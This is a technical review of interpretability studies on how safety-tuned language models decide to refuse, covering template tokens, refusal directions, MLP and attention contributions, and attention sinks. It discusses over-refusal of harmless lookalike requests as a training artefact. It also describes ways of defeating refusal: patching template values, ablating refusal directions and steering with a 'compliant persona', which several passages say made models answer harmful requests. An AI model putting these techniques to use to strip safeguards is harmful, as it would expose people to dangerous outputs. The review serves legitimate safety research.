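For example, if the harmful request scores −10, the harmless one scores +10 and the patched run scores +6, the effect is 16/20, or 0.8.

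Leong and colleagues ranked the heads by their effect when they patched both regions together. They then patched one region at a time, adding heads from most to least important. Patching a small number of heads had a large effect at the template but little effect at the words of the request. In most models, this gap stayed wide however many heads they added.

This answers part of the objection to the attention result. If those heads had attended to the template without using information from it, replacing the value vectors there would have made little difference. The comparison between the template and the words of the request is less conclusive, because the template tokens already contained information from the harmful request when the words were patched.

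The effect also appeared in the models' replies, not just in the probe's score. When Leong and colleagues replaced template values in some of the heads during generation, the models complied with many harmful requests. This worked about as well as specialised jailbreak attacks, and in some cases better.

The experiments show that these six models rely heavily on template tokens when they start to refuse. All six had already been through safety training, so the results can't show whether training created that reliance. Leong and colleagues don't claim that every safety-trained model has it. They also triggered refusals partway through a reply with a direction taken from the template, so the models can refuse from positions outside the template as well.

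### What chat tuning adds at the template

To see what training changed, researchers need to compare a chat model with the base model it came from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this for Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, in the middle of the network. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the hidden states of both models into one shared list of features:

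$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $f_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active on a given token, and is the same for both models. Each model has its own vector $d_j$ for the feature and its own constant $b$. If a feature has a long vector in the chat model and almost none in the base model, it is a candidate for something that chat tuning introduced. Minder and colleagues scored this as

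$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

and called a feature chat-only if the score was at least 0.9. Vectors of equal length give 0.5, and a base vector one-tenth as long as the chat vector gives 0.95.

The usual way of training a crosscoder exaggerated the difference between the base and chat models. It found 3,176 chat-only features, but about two-thirds of them were also present in the base model's hidden states. A revised method found 134, only one of which was also present there.

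Forty percent of the 134 chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. Several of the features concern refusal. One responds strongly to "How to build a bomb?" and not at all to a hostile remark about French people, while another does the reverse. Others respond to false statements by the user, jokes, requests for a summary, or the reply length the user wants. Chat tuning seems to have added many kinds of information about the request, and refusal is only one of the behaviors the model can base on that information.

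Minder and colleagues then tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on template tokens. They ran both models on 512 conversations and combined their hidden states at layer 13, using the chat model's at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. They fed the combined states into the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact chat model's.

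The divergence was 0.239 over the full reply and 0.507 over nine early tokens. These numbers only mean something next to the results for other mixtures:

| Hidden states at layer 13 | Full reply | Nine early tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's at every token | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| Chat model's at template tokens, base model's elsewhere | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| Base model's, with the crosscoder's features switched to their chat versions | about 0.12 | about 0.23 |
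| Chat model's at every token | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows how much the chat model's predictions change when it loses everything that tuning altered up to layer 13. Restoring the template tokens removes 52 percent of that divergence early in the reply, but only 15 percent over the whole reply. Using all the crosscoder's features, as in the third row, removes 78 percent early and 59 percent over the whole reply. Minder and colleagues also ranked 3,176 features by how specific they were to the chat model. Adding the top half at every token did about as well as restoring the template tokens, whereas adding the bottom half removed only 6 percent of the early divergence.

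The nine early tokens are the second through the tenth. Minder and colleagues left out the first because the model predicts it directly from the last template token, where the hybrid has the chat model's hidden state. Including it would have made the template look more important.

A few tokens evidently have a large influence on how a reply begins. But the experiment used ordinary conversations, so it measures chat behaviour in general and doesn't isolate refusal. The first row also shows that the two models differ most at the start of ordinary replies. The front-loading that Qi and colleagues found is therefore not unique to safety training, although safety training may make use of it.

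The comparison is also biased towards the template. Pretraining does little to teach a base model what a turn marker means, so its hidden states there would differ from the chat model's even if tuning had only taught the chat model whose turn it was. The hybrid's template tokens also include the start token and the user header, which contain no information about the request. A useful control would restore the chat model's hidden states at an equal number of ordinary tokens near the end of the request.

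An earlier crosscoder gives a rough idea of what happens without the template. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, used it to compare the same two Gemma models on text without turn markers, although they suspected that some chat-specific features might be more active on those markers. Minder and colleagues later found that 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6 percent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 percent in their own crosscoder of the same type, which was trained on text with the template. They suggest that the missing template may explain some of the difference, but their crosscoder was also more than four times as large.

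Chat tuning changed what Gemma represents at these tokens, which experiments on chat models alone can't show. It remains uncertain whether the features themselves are new. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned during tuning from an old one that has started to respond to different tokens. A feature that the base model already used to represent dangerous requests elsewhere in the text could look chat-only if tuning made it active at the end of the turn. The training view fits either account, since in both cases tuning would have moved the information to the template.

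### Testing whether training is the cause

The most direct test of the training view is to change the training data and see whether refusal changes. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the wording of the training replies to study false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model trained on standard refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

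Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the harmful requests the same and varied the replies. A standard reply has a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by an explanation of the danger. In one version, they removed the stock refusal, and in another they worded it in 15 different ways. In a third, they put a fixed phrase unrelated to safety, "Thank you for asking!", before the explanation.

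The table gives the share of harmless lookalike requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training, on two test sets:

| Replies to harmful requests in training | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% |
| Refusal in varied wording, then explanation | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% |
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 41% |

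All four versions complied with only 2 to 6 percent of harmful requests. The neutral phrase did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal, so a fixed opening causes much of the damage regardless of its wording.

A plausible explanation is that a fixed opening reduces the safety response to one choice. If every such reply starts with "Thank", the model only has to learn whether to produce that word, and it makes that choice at the last template token. Explanations start in different ways depending on the request, so there is no single first word to learn.

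Two other results fit this account. With stock refusals, the model's probabilities for the first token were more concentrated on a few options, for both harmful and lookalike requests. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal sentence to the end of the reply, the model answered 60 and 54 percent of the lookalikes, compared with 39 and 41 percent when that sentence came first.

They also checked by hand which words in the lookalike requests most influenced the model. After training on explanations alone, the most influential words were meaningful parts of the request in 78 of 79 cases from XSTest. After training on stock refusals followed by explanations, they were meaningful parts in only 7 cases, and in 48 the influence came from an isolated risky word.

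In a further experiment, they added the stock refusal only to replies to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88 percent, while its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing barely changed. But the model answered fewer questions about money whichever word they chose.

This is good evidence for the general mechanism behind the training view, that regularities in the training text can create a shortcut to refusal. But Kim and Kim varied the reply, not the template. The shortcut they found leads from risky words in the request to a fixed opening in the reply. It may well pass through the template tokens, but they didn't measure where in the model it runs.

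Another test uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Maruyama and Pace examined 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from near random initialisation to the finished chat model. Their post is exploratory, and LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against text produced with language models, so the results call for some caution. At each checkpoint, they computed difference-in-means directions at layer 15 for each of seven kinds of harm and for all seven together.

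The direction changed abruptly between the base model and the first checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, then changed little during the rest of post-training. The change was similar for all seven kinds of harm. Maruyama and Pace also added directions from different checkpoints to the finished model. Directions from late pretraining modestly affected how often it refused, while those from any post-training checkpoint had a much larger effect.

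Post-training therefore coincides with a large change in how this model represents harm, although a usable representation existed before it. The steering result is hard to interpret because, if fine-tuning shifted the model's representations as a whole, a direction from the base model would work poorly in the finished one even if the base model had used it in the same way. Maruyama and Pace raise this possibility themselves. They also compare stages of training rather than token positions, so their comparison shows when the change happened but can't show that refusal moved to the template.

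Their work casts doubt on one kind of evidence that might seem to support the training view. Even near random initialisation, before the model had learned anything about harm, their directions separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of about 0.9 or more. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. When a language model reworded the test requests, the early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, because the probes had mostly been picking up vocabulary.

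Leong and colleagues also trained their compliance probe on requests from a harmful test set and ordinary instructions from another source. Its 98.7 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that safety training put anything at the last token. Their patching results are stronger evidence because they show that changing the template's values changes the model's behavior.

None of these experiments compares how much a base model and its safety-trained version rely on the template. One way to do this would be to repeat Leong and colleagues' patching on both models with the same prompts. Base models refuse less reliably, so the comparison would need a measure that works for both, such as the probability of a refusal when the prompt includes a few examples of refusing.

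A stronger test would be to fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same requests and replies, one with a fixed template and the other with turn markers that change from example to example. If training ties refusal to particular tokens, the second copy should rely less on the boundary between request and reply. If it relied on the boundary just as much, the tokens' position just before the reply would matter more than their identity.

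## The view that the template only passes on a decision

The third explanation, the relay view, gives the template tokens no special role. On this view, the model detects a dangerous request while processing the request's own words. The template tokens sit between the request and the reply, so anything the model computes about the request has to pass through their positions before it can affect the first word of the answer. Researchers therefore find refusal at the template, but any other tokens in the same place would carry the decision just as well.

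### What the order of tokens guarantees

The first argument for the relay view needs no experiment. The prompts "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" both begin with "How to make a", and the causal mask makes the hidden states over those words identical at every layer. No sign of danger can therefore exist before the word "bomb". Only the question mark and the five template tokens after it can reflect the entire request, so a summary of the whole request, whether of its danger, language or topic, can appear only at these six positions. The model computes the first token of the reply at the last of them.

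Attention in one layer reads hidden states that earlier layers produced, so information needs at least one layer for each move between positions. If the model takes ten layers to represent "bomb" as dangerous, the template can receive that result at layer 11 at the earliest. If the template only passes on a decision, the signal should therefore start at the harmful word and appear in deeper layers at later positions in the prompt.

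The argument doesn't establish when the information has to reach the template, so it can't explain why refusal is readable so early at Llama 3's end-of-turn token. It also leaves open what the information is. The template could receive a finished decision to refuse. It could also receive a judgement that the request is harmful, or just the fact that somebody wants to make a bomb, and compute the rest. The strict form of the relay view is true only if the template receives the finished decision.

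The argument also doesn't favour the template over the request's last token, which can attend to every word too. But the input up to that token doesn't show whether the request has ended. After "How to make a bomb", the user might have continued with "-shaped cake". The end-of-turn token is the first to show that the request is complete, which is a reason for a model to delay its decision until the template. This reason fits the relay view only loosely, because it depends on what the token marks as well as its position.

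### Tracing refusal back to the harmful word

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, mapped the positions and layers from which a harmful request can trigger a refusal. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they patched hidden states from the bomb question into a run on the cake question, one token position and three consecutive layers at a time. They scored each patch by the cross-entropy of "I'm sorry", which falls as those words become more probable. Because the model sometimes followed "I'm" with "happy", they also recorded which patches produced a full refusal.

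Patches before the harmful word changed nothing, because the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to it. Patching "bomb" itself had a strong effect even in shallow layers, where a patch does little more than swap the word. Patching the question mark had almost no effect in shallow layers, but in the middle layers it had the strongest effect of any position. The effect weakened at the positions after the question mark and partly returned at the last token. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory and argue that the model constructs its refusal just after the harmful word.

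They repeated the experiment on 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, aligning the results at the harmful word because the prompts differed in length. The share of patches that caused a refusal was high at the harmful word and the tokens immediately after it, then declined. The layers where patching worked best became deeper with distance from the harmful word, which is the diagonal pattern a relay should produce.

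A further comparison used 160 pairs and two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to test patches at the token right after the harmful word and at the last token of the input. With a patch one token wide and three layers deep, patching the token after the harmful word made Llama refuse in more than 60 percent of cases at best, compared with about 30 percent for the last token. Patches three tokens wide were also more effective at the earlier position.

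With patches six tokens wide, the last position went from behind to slightly ahead. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the window reaching back into the harmful part of the request when the prompt is short. But in these models' usual templates, a six-token window ending at the last token covers the whole template region plus one token of the request, so we can't tell from this result whether the extra effect came from the request or from patching all the template tokens together. A five-token window would have tested the template region alone.

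These experiments show that the hidden state just after the harmful word is enough to cause a refusal, but they do not show that the model has decided by then. If the hidden state at the question mark encoded only that the request concerns a bomb, the model could still make the decision at the template tokens, which can attend to the question mark.

The comparison is also biased against the last token. When a patch changes only that token, every other position still represents a question about cake, and the remaining layers can attend to them again. The second word of the reply comes from a new position, which also attends to a largely unpatched prompt. This could explain some of the replies that began with "I'm" and continued with "happy". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence concerns sufficiency. They did not test necessity by patching the cake state into the bomb run.

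The peak on the question mark also fits the workspace view. The question mark is a punctuation mark with a constant embedding at the end of the request, and supporters of this view expect a model to collect information at that kind of token.

Other examples fit that reading less well. In Qwen2.5-7B, Hu and colleagues traced a request for a list of porn sites and found that the effect passed from "porn" to "site", an ordinary word with a meaning to preserve. In a request for a guide to hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, it passed from "hack" to the words that followed. A token's position next to the harmful word may therefore matter more than whether the token is punctuation.

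When a request ends with the harmful word and no punctuation, as in "How to make a bomb", the token after that word is the end-of-turn token, so a peak there would fall inside the template. An average taken across requests at the token after the harmful word therefore mixes ordinary words, punctuation and template tokens.

### Harmfulness in the request, refusal at the end of the template

Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are different steps, and models sometimes do one without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such cases to compare what the last token of the request and the last token of the template represent in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

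For each position, they collected hidden states from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. These two groups served as reference points. They then took the model's mistakes and measured which group each one resembled. One version of the measure uses cosine similarity:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

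where $h$ is a hidden state and each $\mu$ is the centre of a reference group. A positive score means that the hidden state is closer to the refused harmful requests. The mistakes fell on different sides at the two positions:

| Request | Model's response | Closer group at the last request token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answers | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
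| Harmless | Refuses | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Requests therefore group by whether they are harmful at the request's last token, and by whether the model refuses them at the template's last token. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, which in Llama 2 meant every template token and the three tokens before the end of the request. Only at the request's last token did both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones group by harmfulness in all the models.

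This supports the claim that the model starts processing the request's harmfulness before the template, but it counts against the view that the template only passes on a decision. If that view were right, the model's mistakes should be grouped the same way at both positions. But a harmful request that the model goes on to answer is grouped with harmful requests at the end of the request and with acceptable ones at the end of the template. The team had first observed that the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were removed, which also counts against this view.

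*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the counterargument that the model's assessment of the harm might have changed by the last template token. That position would then still represent harmfulness, but with errors that match the model's behaviour. To rule this out, the paper extracts two directions and tests them separately.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are both difference-in-means directions, the first taken from the last request token and the second from the last template token. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 is only about 0.1, but adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they can't be distinguished with an ordinary refusal test.

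Their reply inversion task solves this by assigning opposite words to refusal and a judgment of harm. They give the model a request and ask, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

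One objection to this test is that its refusal rate is the share of "No" answers, and answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. If the refusal direction produces "No" instead of an actual refusal, perhaps it doesn't control refusal at all. The team replied that the prompt allows only two answers and that the "refusal direction" is named for its function. They think the direction pushes the model towards words that express refusal in the context, and they would expect a mixture of "No" answers and real refusals without the forced choice.

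The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer would also stay "No" if the direction did nothing. The bomb example is more informative. The model normally answers "Certainly", but in the version on Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", even though "No" here means that building a bomb is harmless. This suggests that the direction affects the model's choice of words without changing its judgement of harm.

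Whether it also represents a more general intention to decline is still uncertain. Later work has adopted the distinction anyway. *HARC* (2026), for example, trains models to keep the two directions coupled across the prompt and the reply.

### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

If the model recognises harm in the request and later decides how to behave, some part of the network must connect the two. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this part by separating what attention adds to the residual stream from what the feed-forward networks (MLPs) add. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their chat versions. In the chat models, they took measurements at the position just before the reply.

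To measure support for refusal, they treated a hidden state as if it were the network's final one and read off the scores it would give to possible next words:

$$R(h) = \log \sum_{r} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $r$ runs over words that open refusals, $c$ over words that open compliant answers, and $z_w(h)$ is the score for word $w$. The change in $R$ when a component adds its output measures how much that component writes towards refusal. The part that depends on harm, its harm-selective writing, is the average change on harmful requests minus the average change on harmless ones. For example, if a layer raises $R$ on average by 3 on harmful requests and by 1 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 2.

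In all 36 models, probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests more easily using attention's output than using the feed-forward output, especially in early layers. In every chat model, however, the feed-forward networks contributed more harm-selective support for refusal than attention did. After post-training, their contribution was larger in all 18 pairs and came more from later layers, with the typical share from the last quarter of the layers rising from 23 to 64 percent.

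Information about the request can reach a template token only through attention, so the finding that harm first becomes visible there through attention is partly guaranteed. Probes scored about as high on base models as on chat models, but this doesn't establish that base models already recognise harm. Maruyama and Pace found that probes can score well from vocabulary alone, even in a nearly untrained network.

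The feed-forward finding counts more against the strict relay view, because it concerns computation at the last template position. The information arriving there does not yet seem to push the model towards words like "Sorry". But the measure can detect a decision only once it resembles a choice of output words, so it would miss a decision that arrived in another form until late layers translated it.

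Weng and colleagues also tested the link by intervention. They gave a harmless request the attention outputs of a matched harmful one over a block of layers, again at the position before the reply. They then repeated this patch while resetting a later block of feed-forward outputs to their values from the original harmless run. The share of the effect that the reset blocks is

$$\frac{S_{\text{patch}} - S_{\text{patch+reset}}}{S_{\text{patch}} - S_{\text{clean}}}$$

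where $S$ is the final refusal score in each condition. If the patch raises the score from −8 to −2 and the reset brings it down to −6, the reset has blocked 4 of 6 points, or 67 percent.

Without reasoning enabled, the reset blocked 64 percent of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 65 percent in Qwen3-8B and 82 percent in Gemma 4 12B. The models' replies changed too. Gemma normally refused 14 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 58 after the attention patch and 16 after the reset. In a separate comparison on new prompts, resetting attention at the same later layers blocked at most 19 percent of the effect and strengthened it in two of the three models.

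The pathway is clearer in some models than in others. In Qwen3.5-9B, the reset blocked only 19 percent of the effect, and the attention patch hadn't made the model refuse more. In the three main models, resetting a random set of later feed-forward layers also blocked part of the effect, though less than resetting the chosen layers did. The difference was small in Gemma, where the random layers accounted for 73 percent and the chosen layers for 82 percent. The experiment therefore supports a role for later feed-forward layers in general more strongly than for a particular set of them.

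One control experiment favours the view that the template only relays a decision. Six base models and their chat versions received the same plain text, with no chat template, ending in "Assistant response:". At the final colon, the feed-forward networks still contributed more towards refusal in the chat version of every pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total contribution rose from 1.1 in the base model to 6.2 in the chat model. This step can evidently happen at an ordinary colon when a reply comes next.

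The template may still add something, because the same chat model scored 12.3 with its usual format. The concentration in late layers was also less consistent without the template, increasing in only two of the six pairs.

In models that reason before answering, the reasoning separates the end of the prompt from the start of the visible answer. In six Qwen models, the feed-forward layers wrote little towards refusal a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then much more just before the answer. With reasoning disabled, Qwen3's template still inserts an empty reasoning block after the assistant header. In the two models that Weng and colleagues checked, the writing towards refusal was stronger at the end of this block than at the header. This writing seems to be tied to the start of the answer, as the relay view predicts, although the empty block also consists of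 fixed tokens.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a similar sequence of steps between attention heads. It distinguishes detection heads, which detect harm, from refusal heads, which contribute to the refusal direction. In five of six models, swapping only the detection heads' output between harmful and neutral prompts accounted for 20 to 35 percent of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution when swapped one way, and 39 to 71 percent when swapped the other way. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7 and 18 percent. In most of these models, then, the detection heads affect the refusal heads, but a large part of the difference reaches the refusal heads by other paths.

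In at least one model, no single direction at the end of the prompt carries the decision. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tests removing refusal directions from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing the direction found at the end of the prompt reversed only 4 percent of refusals on new requests, and removing the one found at the last reasoning token reversed none. Removing a direction averaged over the reasoning stopped 88 percent of refusals, but only because the output became incoherent. The usual account of one direction near the template therefore doesn't apply to every model, though these results don't identify where in the model the decision occurs.

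### Personas and spoken requests

A refusal that is readable halfway through the network can still fail to reach the reply. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li made two models behave like an unrestricted expert. They built a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting system prompts that demanded complete answers with ones that demanded evasion, and added it at layer 20. They then tried to bring refusal back on 313 harmful requests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, were:

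| Intervention | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% |
| Persona, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

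Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but the persona blocks its expression in later layers. Removing the persona at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8 percent, but this result is less informative than it looks because it only cancels the addition at the layer where they made it. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect because they hadn't added it yet. Removing it at layers 22 and 24 partly restored refusal, which is better evidence because other layers had already processed the altered states by then.

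The failure of early refusal addition is also hard to interpret. A safety classifier flagged 98 percent of the resulting replies as unsafe, but another judge detected almost no harmful information in them, so the intervention may have disrupted the text in some other way. Even without early refusal addition, 56 percent of Llama's replies under persona steering were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off-topic.

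The persona result shows that a refusal signal in the middle layers doesn't determine the reply. The model may already have decided to refuse by then, since strong enough steering in a late layer could override a finished decision. The steering also changed every token position at once, so the result is evidence about layer depth but not about the template's role.

Spoken requests offer another way to separate the input from the decision. An audio language model connects a speech encoder to a text model that has usually already had safety training. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) used 588 pairs of synthetic speech clips and five audio models to test whether refusal depends on the connection between the encoder and the text model or on the text model itself. At each site they tested, they removed a direction separating harmful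 from harmless requests and measured the change in the refusal margin, a score much like the one Weng and colleagues used for the first word of the reply.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the main model, removal at layer 16 of 28 lowered the margin by 7.10 from a starting value of 6.85. Removal at the connection to the speech encoder lowered it by 0.013. The other four models also showed their largest effects in the middle or late layers of the text model. Setting the encoder's output to zero lowered Qwen's margin by 4.7, so the speech input still mattered, but the tested directions at the connection did not carry its effect.

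The size of the layer 16 effect depends on which harmless requests are used for comparison. The harmful clips used natural commands and the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction partly captured the form of the request. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect fell to 1.79. Lowering the margin also didn't reliably produce harmful answers. Removing the direction lowered the margin by a similar amount in Qwen and DeSTA, another of the five models, but it turned 75 percent of Qwen's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA's.

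A probe can detect harmfulness at an early layer without the model having decided to refuse by that layer. At layer 8, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there lowered the margin by only 0.10. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered it by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when only one layer loses the direction, although layer 15 has a large effect on its own and could account for much of the combined result. Foo and Lee say that their interventions identify what the margin depends on, not where the model computes refusal.

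The comparison between speech and text favours the relay view most. Foo and Lee gave the same requests to the text model as written words and extracted a direction at the last template token. Removing this direction while the model processed speech had 99 percent of the effect of removing the direction found with speech. The same late signal can therefore follow very different input tokens.

The reverse transfer was weaker, at 73 percent. The model may also have formed an internal transcript of the speech, which would make the two inputs more alike than they seem. Both directions came from the end of the same kind of template, so the experiment varies the request but not the template.

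## Are attention sinks the tokens that carry refusal?

In Llama 3, the start token attracts the most attention, while researchers find the refusal direction at the end-of-turn token. Both are fixed tokens with no content of their own, but the start token can't carry the refusal decision because it comes before the request and has no access to it. An attention sink later in the prompt could hold information about the request. Even a sink without that information could influence refusal by changing how much an attention head takes from other tokens.

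### Why the first token can't hold the decision

Papers on attention sinks usually count positions from 0, so the start token is at position 0. The causal mask leaves it only one token to attend to, itself. If $s$ is the match between its query and its key, its attention weight is

$$A_{00} = \frac{\exp(s)}{\exp(s)} = 1$$

whatever $s$ is. Each head therefore outputs the start token's own value vector. Let $W_V$ be the matrix that turns a hidden state into a value vector, and $W_O$ the matrix that maps a head's output back into the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation and the sum over heads, the next layer's hidden state is

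$$x_0^{(l+1)} = x_0^{(l)} + W_O W_V x_0^{(l)} + \text{FFN}\big(x_0^{(l)} + W_O W_V x_0^{(l)}\big)$$

Only $x_0^{(l)}$ appears on the right-hand side. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, starting from the token's embedding, so the hidden state at every layer is a function of that embedding alone.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, give a version of this derivation and check it on eight prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the start token's hidden state had a standard deviation of exactly zero across prompts at every layer they measured, but the next token's hidden state varied.

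The start token's hidden state is identical for a bomb request and a book request, so no probe on that state can distinguish the two. Copying the state from one run into the other also changes nothing.

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) changed the attention mask to put information in the start token. At one layer, they let that token attend to all later tokens while the model processed the prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B then averaged 78.6 percent accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 77.3 percent using ordinary step-by-step prompting. The start token also became a weaker sink, and more attention went to the prompt's content. Models can evidently use content at the first position, but the ordinary mask prevents the start token from taking in any of the prompt.

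### What sinks contain

Some models don't add a start token, and sinks can form elsewhere, so Ruscio and colleagues also tested what information sinks hold. They trained probes on 64 Wikipedia passages about four topics to identify the topic from the hidden state at each position and layer. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

In layer 5 of Qwen2.5-3B, which adds no start token, the first position received 99 percent of the attention from the head that attended to it most, and the probe's accuracy there was 0.22. The most readable positions listed were all in Mistral-7B. The probe's accuracy at those positions was 0.40 to 0.42, and they received only 0.3 to 0.6 percent of attention, even from the most attentive head. That is close to an even share, which would be about 0.4 percent per token across 256 tokens.

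These accuracies are noisy, with a standard error of about 0.05 for 64 passages. The best scores also come from thousands of combinations of layer and position, so some would be high by luck. The probe scored 0.31 even at Llama's start token, whose hidden state is the same for every passage, so the passage can't explain that score. A probe for topic also doesn't test whether a sink holds information about harm. The derivation is much stronger evidence about the start token than these measurements.

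Ruscio and colleagues also moved the start token to position 8, and in a separate test replaced it with a random uncommon token. The table gives the attention from the most attentive head:

| Model | Change | Position measured | Attention received | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Start token moved to 8 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Start token moved to 8 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
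| Llama-3.2-1B | Random token at 0 | 0 | under 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Start token moved to 8 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Random token at 0 | 0 | under 0.40 | 0.34 |

In both models, a strong attention sink appeared wherever the start token was placed. When the first position held a random token, it lost nearly all its attention in Llama, but Mistral's figures don't show a clear drop.

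The moved token is a sink that can attend to the eight tokens before it, so it could hold some content, as a template token could. But its topic accuracy in Llama is 0.37, which is too close to the 0.31 at the constant start token to show that it does.

Sinks do pass on one piece of information, the identity of the token at the sink. In two of Qwen's heads, the identity of the first token explained 91 and 86 percent of the variation along the main direction of their output. In Llama, the heads that attended most to the start token produced similar outputs whatever the passage, with an average cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.14 for the heads that attended to it least. A chat prompt always begins with the same token, so this signal can't determine whether the model refuses.

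### Sinks that form later in the prompt

The causal mask doesn't rule out a sink that comes after the request. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for sinks throughout long mathematical reasoning traces in 11 model families. They distinguish primary sinks, which form in the same early layer as the start-token sink and last through the network, from secondary sinks, which appear in middle layers and last for 2 to 22 layers.

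Some primary sinks are template tokens. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1 and 2 belong to the chat template and act as sinks alongside the start token. They come before the request, so they can't hold information about it either.

Secondary sinks can form anywhere in the text, usually on tokens with little meaning. In one DeepSeek-14B trace, they appeared at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530. Their hidden states looked ordinary until layer 22, where the feed-forward network pushed them towards the start token's direction and made them much larger. But they already formed a separate cluster by layer 19, so earlier layers had largely determined which tokens would become sinks.

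A secondary sink has access to all the text before it, but it may pass on little of that information. Wong and colleagues identify sinks by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start token's hidden state. At exactly 0.95, the part of a sink's hidden state that points in other directions is 31 percent as long as the full vector. Sink hidden states are at least ten times as long as ordinary ones, so that part could be three times as long as an ordinary hidden state. High similarity therefore doesn't prove that a secondary sink holds no information about the earlier text. The value vectors are better evidence that it passes on little, because they were smaller than average, as in a no-op sink. But Wong and colleagues didn't test what information the value vectors carried.

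Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks in several Qwen families but not in Llama 3.1, where the refusal direction can be read at the end-of-turn token. This suggests that a template token can carry refusal without being a secondary sink. The comparison isn't exact, because their experiments used mathematical reasoning rather than harmful chat requests.

It is also hard to measure whether a token near the end of a prompt is a sink. The usual sink score averages the attention a position receives from itself and later positions, but only four positions follow Llama 3's end-of-turn token before the reply starts. A useful measurement would have to include the reply and compare the template tokens with nearby words, since recent tokens often get more attention. Leong and colleagues found that attention shifts from the request to the template, but they measured a change between harmful and harmless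 requests, not whether a token attracts unusually high attention overall.

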